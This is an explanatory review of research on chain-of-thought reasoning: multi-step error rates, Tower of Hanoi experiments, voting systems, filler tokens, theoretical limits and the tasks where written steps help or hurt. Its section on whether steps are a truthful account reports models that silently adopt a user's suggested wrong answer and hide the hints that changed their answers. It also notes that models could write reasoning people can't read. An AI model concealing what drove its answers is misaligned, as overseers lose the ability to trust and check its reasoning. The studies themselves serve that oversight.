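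The team also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. No model could process more than six when answering directly. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. In the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and addition is an easy test because a model can add the numbers in any order.

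Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and found that no single number of words per turn was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse when it had many turns with few words in each. Gemma 3 12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn, and did badly in between.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, N disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

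In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit.

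A constant error rate per move can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.995 would solve 73% of six-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve.

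Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit into the 64,000 tokens allowed, and some models stopped early, stating that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few tests. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

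The token limit also can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the latest position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, as they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

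Lawsen's other objection, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was clearly right. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be together. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot all cross, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed the impossible cases and replied that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable versions. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when some steps require a search and others follow a routine.

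### A million moves, with a vote on each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy for choosing the next move:

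1. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model outputs a move and the resulting position, which the program puts into the next prompt. The program leaves out the rest of the history, so the prompt contains no record of past mistakes for the model to imitate.

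One request per move would not be enough on its own, since even an error rate of one in 1,000 would make a million correct moves practically impossible. The program therefore asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p > 0.5 and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

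1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. To complete all n steps with probability t, the program needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up,

which grows only as the logarithm of n. This is what it means for p = 0.99 and t = 0.95:

| Steps | All right without voting | Lead needed (k) | Expected number of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
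| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3 | about 3,100 |
| 1,000,000 | practically never | 4 | about 4.1 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically never | 6 | about 6.1 billion |

Meyerson and colleagues also worked out the cost of asking for m moves at a time. If one move costs c, the total is about

c·n·k / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1)).

If each request asks for one move (m = 1), the total cost grows as n log n, where n is the number of steps. With more moves per request, the cost grows exponentially in m, because votes count together only if every move in them matches. For a million steps with 99% accuracy per move (p = 0.99), asking for 100 moves per request would cost about twice as much in total as asking for one, and asking for 1,000 would cost about 17,000 times as much.

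In the formula, a request for ten moves costs ten times as much as a request for one, but the rules and strategy take up the same space in either prompt. If p is 0.999, requesting ten moves at a time would add only about 1% to the formula's cost and would send the rules a tenth as often. The cheapest division may therefore be slightly coarser than one move per request, provided the model is just as reliable on each move when asked for ten.

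### What the million-move run depended on

To choose a model, the team first measured error rates on a sample of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the small non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 mini cost much less for the same overall reliability, so they used it with k = 3.

The formulas assume that errors are independent, which was only roughly true. If errors had been fully independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong far more often when the program accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, and asked again.

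One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in sample replies with wrong answers, the model had read the bottom disk of one peg as the top one. The main danger for any voting scheme is that samples share the same mistake. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that extra samples reduce random variation but may leave a systematic error unchanged. If the model misreads a position the same way more than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

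This may be why voting helped little when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3 12B on the running totals. The votes all followed the same history, including any mistakes in it, and the model answered directly. Chains of thought with the same number of tokens worked much better than voting. In MAKER, each vote came with its own written reasoning and started from a position that earlier votes had already checked.

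The checking used many tokens. A plain list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, while the shortest reply that Meyerson and colleagues printed has 256, and every move needed at least three replies. At that length, the whole run would take about 800 million tokens of output. Keeping all the earlier work in the prompt, as least-to-most prompting does, would have used far more. If each answer has r tokens, the model has to read about rn²/2 tokens of old answers over n requests, which hardly matters for a list of twelve words but comes to 5 trillion tokens for a million answers of 10 tokens each.

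Since a short program can solve the puzzle, the result is useful mainly as a guide to tasks whose steps no ordinary program can perform. Those tasks also need someone to define the steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. Their method works only if each step is small enough that the model is likely to answer it correctly and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

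They first tried to remove this condition on multiplication problems. In one set of requests, the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and in another set it voted on the proposals. The program repeated this for the smaller problems, up to a fixed depth. The model had to judge between the proposals because two good plans may differ in wording, which makes exact matching less useful. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every test product of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, more in both cases than with a single request. Multiplication is a favorable case, since textbooks explain how to split it. The models that other teams trained in 2026 to split competition problems had no such method to follow.

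## Whether the content of the steps does the work

Written steps may improve a model's answers for any of three reasons. The steps may carry intermediate results that the model needs later, like the carry in long addition. The additional tokens may be enough on their own, since each one brings more computation whatever word it is. Or the step-by-step format may be a cue. Text that includes working probably ends in a correct answer more often than text that doesn't, so a model may answer better just by imitating such text.

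Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the text between the question and the answer. If only the number of tokens matters, a row of dots as long as the chain of thought should work equally well. If the format is a cue, changing a number in one step should make little difference, because the layout stays the same. If the model uses the results written in the steps, replacing the steps with dots should remove the gain, and a wrong number should lead to a wrong answer. More than one explanation can be partly true, and their relative importance may vary by task.

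### Exemplars with faulty reasoning

In an early experiment, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) rewrote by hand the reasoning in the GSM8K exemplars of Wei and colleagues. The model saw these exemplars in its prompt and then wrote its own steps. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The experiment tested the 2022 model text-davinci-002 on 800 problems.

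| Exemplars | Working for the chocolate problem | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | None | 15.4 |
| Correct reasoning | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 |
| Steps out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74 they had 32 left, and originally Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1 |
| Steps about something else | Patricia wants to donate 19 inches of her hair | 11.0 |

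The 6 in the invalid version has no basis, and the researchers chose it only to make the calculation reach 39. Even so, the model kept 81% of the accuracy it had with correct exemplars. Since it scored 15.4% with no reasoning at all, it is fairer to say that it kept about 73% of the gain over that baseline.

The model did not copy the nonsense in the exemplars. When it got the right answer, its own steps were almost always valid, so the experiment is not strong evidence that the content of the steps hardly matters. It shows that the model learned from the exemplars mainly to write relevant steps in a sensible order, and that it could already do the arithmetic. This fits the finding of Kojima and colleagues that "Let's think step by step" could provide most of the benefit of exemplars.

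The last row of the table suggests that the model's own steps matter too. When the exemplars were about something else, the model also wrote about other topics, such as cats and dogs, in 15 of the 20 chains that Wang and colleagues read. It did worse than with no steps.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that when they fine-tuned a model on long chains of thought, including incorrect ones did little harm, but the structure of the chains was critical.

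### Dots in place of steps

Filler tokens are a sequence, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, that is the same for every question. They contain no information about the problem, so they directly test whether extra computation alone is enough to improve answers. Models from 2023, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with them on common benchmarks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether a transformer could learn to use them.

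Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model can solve this by adding up every pair and checking whether a third item completes the sum. These checks don't depend on each other, so the model can do one at each dot.

Pfau and colleagues trained models with 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the models reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots, accuracy was 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six items, the models didn't need dots.

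Learning to use the dots was difficult. Models succeeded when half of their training examples had written steps that added the pairs independently. Models trained only on dots did no better than with direct answers. In another experiment, later written steps depended on earlier ones, and eight of nine models failed to transfer anything from those steps to the dots.

Filler tokens such as dots make a computation wider without making it longer. Each dot adds another vector to every layer, and these vectors can be processed in parallel, but a dot doesn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares adding filler tokens to enlarging the layers, and a chain of thought to adding new ones. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still limited to the circuit class TC0.

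Extra width can still help with problems that look sequential. If the first step has only a few possible results, the model can work out the second step for all of them at once, then pick the answer it needs. A hard step may also fit into fewer layers when the model spreads it over several tokens, which leaves more layers for the next step.

### Large models and filler

More recent large models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits this discovery to Ryan Greenblatt. In December 2025, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition math problems directly, and it got 45% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, it got 51%. It also got 51% when the filler was placeholder Latin or several repetitions of the problem. The model did about equally well however the prompt described the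 filler, so the gain doesn't seem to come from being told that there is extra room to think.

Repeating a problem may have an advantage of its own, because the model can process the early part of the text again after it has seen the question at the end. Pfau and colleagues had built a task in which the key to a list of disguised numbers came after the list. Repeating the list raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for written steps.

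How much filler helps depends heavily on the model and the task. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models ten exemplars and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplications had two four-digit numbers. These are four of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, filler (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Multiplication, filler (%) |
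| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Counting did not help Qwen3-235B, though other fillers did. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that helped most with ten exemplars did the most harm with none. It is hard to see why the kind of filler would matter so much if the model needs only room to compute.

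In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question, and Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication without exemplars. The model can't have used the filler to work on the problem in this test. The improvement may instead have come from a change in how the model distributed its attention, or simply from where the answer appeared in the text.

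In other cases, the filler does contain intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, with the logit lens, which translates the vectors in a middle layer into the tokens they most resemble. For one type of question, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number typically appeared at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

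To test whether the model used these values, they copied the stored vectors for 100 dots from one question into another. Both questions asked the model to add the same number, but to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. In the model's ranking of possible answer tokens, the correct answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore held information specific to the question, and the model relied on it to some extent.

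On small systems of equations, filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more tokens. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is consistent with filler adding parallel computation and written steps adding sequential computation.

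### Traces that belong to another problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested meaningful text from the wrong problem, rather than meaningless filler. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One model learned from the paths alone. Another learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the path. The trace listed the squares the algorithm examined and their distances. A third model learned from the same traces shuffled between mazes, so each trace described a search of a different maze.

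| Training data (500,000 mazes) | Paths correct (%) | Correct paths with a valid trace (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 10.0 | no trace |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 0.0 |

Unlike the model given faulty exemplars, the third model wrote irrelevant steps, and it performed slightly better than the model trained on correct traces. Its lead was larger on some unfamiliar types of maze. Training on a mix of correct and shuffled traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone.

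This is the best evidence that steps can help without containing the right results. The model may have used the trace as filler, or the traces may have taught it something general about grids. But the answer in this task is itself a path, which the model writes one move at a time. It can therefore work through the maze in the answer, whatever the trace contains, which it could not do if the answer were a single token.

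### The ceiling of a task

Tests on existing models can't rule out that better training would let a model do without the content of its steps. *Ceiling of a Task* answers this with proofs. One forward pass is a circuit of fixed depth, and so is any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times. The paper calls such circuits shallow if their size is also polynomial in the length of the input. A task's ceiling is the highest accuracy any shallow circuit C can reach on it:

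ceiling = the largest possible value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

where x is a random input for the task and y(x) is its correct answer.

The older results on problems such as the cup game show that a shallow circuit can't be right on *every* input, but it might still fail on only one in a million. The ceiling limits accuracy averaged over inputs, which is what a test would measure. A task is "maximally serial" if its ceiling is no better than guessing once the inputs are long enough.

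The paper proves three theorems that hold for any transformer, however it was trained. According to the necessity theorem, a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a restatement of the question. The proof is that the replacement text could have been in the prompt from the start, so the chain contributes nothing and the remaining procedure is shallow.

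The depth theorem is about writing the chain. Suppose a shallow circuit imitates a model's chains. The difference between its chains and the model's, on a scale from 0 (the same chains with the same probabilities) to 1 (no chain in common), is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. If a model is right 90% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the difference is at least 0.7. A successful model's steps must therefore build on one another, over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

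The locality theorem concerns how the model gets its answer from the finished chain. The model produces the answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute it from the question and the chain. Any long sequence of dependent steps must therefore be complete before the chain ends.

### Tests with a known ceiling

In the main test task, a version of the cup game, the model is given a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out their combined result. The list uses only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which makes the task the word problem of the group A₅. If TC0 and NC1 are different, this problem is maximally serial, and on long inputs a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time, or 1.7%.

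Small transformers trained to write the running result after each rearrangement were 100% accurate on lists of up to 128. Replacing these written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

These figures match the theorem, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because models with erased chains also fell to guessing on an easy task. That task amounts to adding up turns of a dial with 60 positions, and its ceiling is 100%, so a model could in principle solve it in one pass. A model that has learned to read its answer from a chain may be unable to answer without one, even when the task doesn't require it.

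The more informative models, those trained to answer without a chain, stayed accurate on the dial task at a length of 128. On the five-object task, they could follow only about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight, and the theory predicts this growth with the number of layers. The team had given these models the correct running result at every position in training, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the failures.

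Larger models behaved similarly. When the task was described in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-step problems and 29% of eight-step problems with its full chain. With filler, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 3% at any length. They again did as badly on the easy tasks as on the hard ones, so the ceiling alone can't explain the failure.

### Erasing and shuffling on math benchmarks

The team then edited the reasoning chains of four open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. After each edit, the model had to answer immediately. Nobody knows the highest achievable scores on these benchmarks.

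Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Extra tokens therefore did not make up for the missing steps in these models, although the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems without their chains.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

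It would be a mistake to conclude from the first result that the order of the steps doesn't matter. The model had written the chain in its proper order, and by the end the chain usually contained the answer. After the shuffle, the model only had to find the sentence that gave it. Cutting the chain short shows how closely accuracy depends on this. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

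| Share of the chain kept (%) | Accuracy (%) | Problems with the answer already in the kept part (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The model got 13.3% right after a quarter of the chain. It should have done well by that point if it had already determined the answer at the start and the remaining steps did not contribute to it.

### How much models do without any written steps

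Each new generation of models has been able to do more without writing out intermediate steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning before the answer. For each model they estimated a time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for a question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right. The person may use a calculator, pencil and paper.

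GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study in which models could write out their reasoning on software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

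The three-minute figure is rough because the team had measured human times for only some of the benchmarks, from their own small trials or existing data. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The doubling time was about the same when the team used only questions with measured times. They also counted the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

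Some of the questions test factual recall, where a model may remember an answer that a person has to work out. On the other hand, reasoning models rarely have to answer without reasoning, so they might do better with practice. A model can also do in parallel many of the things a person does one at a time, so a three-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model performs three minutes' worth of consecutive steps.

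### Whether the steps are a truthful account

Written steps can contain the results a model needs and still misrepresent how it reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes the reasoning more faithful, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic model closely related to Claude 1.3.

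One version of the method had the model write and answer the subquestions in a single text. The other sent each subquestion to the model in a separate context, then gave it the original question with all the answers. For instance, to decide whether the Shins formed before Paramore, the model would get one request about when the Shins formed and another about when Paramore did.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate contexts |
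| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a mistake in one step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

For the second row, the team had the model put a mistake into one step, continue from there, and answer again. With a chain of thought, more than 90% of the answers stayed the same, as the cue explanation predicts. But the model got 79.7% of the questions right with exemplars and no steps, so it often didn't need them. A mistake has much larger effects on a task that requires the steps. In Rahmani's tests, one wrong line of code corrupted every later state.

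The third row is a more direct test of honesty. The user's message included a wrong answer and the words "I think the correct answer is". The model often gave that answer, but it never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning that Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked. Answering subquestions in separate contexts helped because those contexts didn't include the suggestion. Asking them in a single text gave no protection. Separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with a chain of thought, partly because some subquestions made no sense out of context.

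The same problem is more pressing for reasoning models because they write much more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal vectors, to predict the final answer from a partly written chain. They compared it with a second language model that was given only the text. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a benchmark of mostly factual questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text-only model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate as the chain grew. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

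So the same model may need the steps it writes for a hard question but not the ones it writes for an easy question, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether the steps were needed. The contrast was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which had a noticeable gap between the probe and the text even on the science questions.

Reasoning models also leave out things that influence their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 questions, such as a user's opinion or information the model shouldn't have had, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of these cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

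A model can pick up a hint in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. In a long calculation that the necessity theorem covers, the model has to write its intermediate results into the text, which gives a reader a better chance of following them. But the theorem requires only that the next pass can use the text, so the model could write the results in a form that people can't read.

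## Tasks on which written steps help, make no difference or hurt

Written steps help most on tasks that involve calculation or formal logic. They make little difference on many other tasks and lower accuracy on some. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured this pattern using 1,218 comparisons of a chain of thought with direct answers. The comparisons came from 110 papers, found by searching 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024.

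| Kind of task | Average gain from a chain of thought (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Symbolic (a program could solve it, such as sorting words) | 14.2 |
| Math | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| All others | 0.7 |

Sprague and colleagues did not count the 0.7-point difference as an improvement, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. Combining the direct answers to several prompts might have done as well.

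Written steps can hurt on some tasks even in a category where they help on average. Tong and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they wrote out the deepest logic proofs, as did code-davinci-002 when it used a chain of thought on DROP's football passages. Several of the large gains outside the top three categories came from tasks that implicitly require calculation. One test of spatial reasoning, for example, mainly requires the model to count steps.

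Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains from written steps were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the MATH competition problems. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, answers with and without written steps were about equally accurate. In all these comparisons, the baseline forces models to answer directly, which may be unfair to models that normally write out their steps.

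Thirteen of the datasets mainly tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, which gave 182 pairs of model and dataset. A chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of these pairs, 26 of them on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. To find out why, the team split the questions in these two benchmarks by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. On MMLU, questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the other questions, direct answers were almost as good as answers with a chain of thought.

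An equals sign is a rough marker of calculation, so the result suggests that even on a general-knowledge test, written steps help mostly with the math questions. Because the sign may appear only in the response, it doesn't help anyone decide in advance whether to ask for steps.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves turning the text into a calculation and then carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The calculation could be written as one line of Python, `people = 48 / 1.2`, and running it gives 40.

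Sprague and colleagues had models write such plans as Python programs for math and as logical formulas for logic. The model then either gave the answer immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, software executed the plan, using the Python interpreter for math and the theorem prover Z3 for logic.

On many datasets, having a plan explained only a small part of the gain over direct answers. To get the rest, the models had to work through the plan in writing. Giving the plan to a software solver worked even better in most cases, even though a plan the solver couldn't read was scored as wrong or as a random guess. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a poor substitute for a solver but can be used on any problem.

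Better execution of the plan can account for most of the gain from written steps, even if bad plans cause most of the remaining failures. Zhou and colleagues did find that planning was the main obstacle on GSM8K, but they looked at problems that code-davinci-002 still got wrong with written steps, after a script had corrected most of its arithmetic.

Writing out an execution still brings large gains in current models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the October 2026 tests of program tracing.

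Reasoning sometimes keeps a model from using the tools it has. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent made an error by doing a computation in its reasoning. With thinking switched off, the same agent correctly called the code tool. In another case, the agent decided that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to search for it.

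### Patterns that are hard to put into words

People do worse at some tasks when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks for language models to test whether a chain of thought would also hurt their performance. It usually hurt performance on three of the six.

The first task uses an artificial grammar, a small set of rules that generates strings of letters. The model receives 15 strings that follow the rules and has to classify a new string as valid or invalid. Each invalid string is a valid one with one letter changed.

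In the second task, the model sees a picture of a face and has to find the same person among five other pictures. All five fit the same description, including eye color and hair length, so the description doesn't help the model choose between them.

In the third, the model must learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to. It guesses, gets feedback and goes through the list again, until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. One feature predicts the group correctly for eight of the ten vehicles. The license plate identifies each vehicle, so a model can get all ten right by memorizing which group each plate belongs to.

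| Model | Grammar, direct (%) | Grammar, CoT (%) | Faces, direct (%) | Faces, CoT (%) | Passes needed for vehicles, direct | Passes needed for vehicles, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 | not tested | not tested |

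Liu and colleagues report their largest loss, 36.3 points, on the grammar task, but this figure compares two different models. On a sample of 440 problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. In a further test, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, a loss of about 31 points for the same model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that language expresses broad, simple rules well but complex grammars, fine visual differences and arbitrary exceptions badly. The vehicle results fit this well. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at eight vehicles out of ten, the score from using the simple rule alone, although its prompt still contained the correct answers from earlier passes. When given a strongly worded instruction to match license plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as without. Writing out steps therefore made the model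 likely to choose the wrong method, even though it could still use the right one.

For faces, the effect in people depends on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a replication that found only a fraction of the original effect when people described the face immediately after the video, but nearly the full effect when they described it after a delay, as in the original study. The models had no such delay, so their losses may have a different cause.

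Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found similar losses on a wider range of tasks. Their prompts contained input-output pairs that all followed one unstated rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new input. The nine datasets included grid puzzles, lists of numbers, and SCAN commands. Across 16 models, direct answers were right about 30% of the time and answers with a chain of thought about 25%. On the two datasets where the team varied the number of examples, the gap widened with more examples.

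One cause was that a chain of thought puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer. To measure the effect of this distance alone, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When the team moved the chain of thought in front of the examples, accuracy rose but stayed below that of direct answers. The effect of extra tokens depends on the task, since counting as filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 with math problems.

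The other cause was bad rules, as models were worse at stating a rule than at applying it. On MiniSCAN, a small relative of SCAN, they found the right rule and applied it correctly in 5.3% of cases, but answered 16.7% correctly with a chain of thought, so many of the right answers must have come after a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues think that the model also picks up the pattern without putting it into words, as it does when answering directly, and that this sometimes leads it to the right answer despite faulty reasoning.

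Zheng and colleagues found that written steps hurt on SCAN, although Zhou and colleagues had solved it almost perfectly with least-to-most prompting. Part of the explanation is that Zhou and colleagues' exemplars spelled out the rules, whereas Zheng and colleagues gave only inputs and outputs, so the model had to work out the rules for itself.

Early reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek V3, the model it builds on, averaged 26.5% with direct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 18.7%. The reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens as the models that answered directly.

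### Human limits that models don't share

On the other three tasks that Liu and colleagues adapted, thinking in words hurts people but had mixed effects on models.

One of these tasks is to notice a contradiction, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" together with "A, but it is not the case that B". People become worse at this if they first try to explain how both statements could be true. But on the two larger sets of statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51–53% with direct answers to about 94% with a chain of thought. The human participants had no training in logic, whereas a language model's training data contains a great deal of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, however, lost between 4 and 8 points on the same sets.

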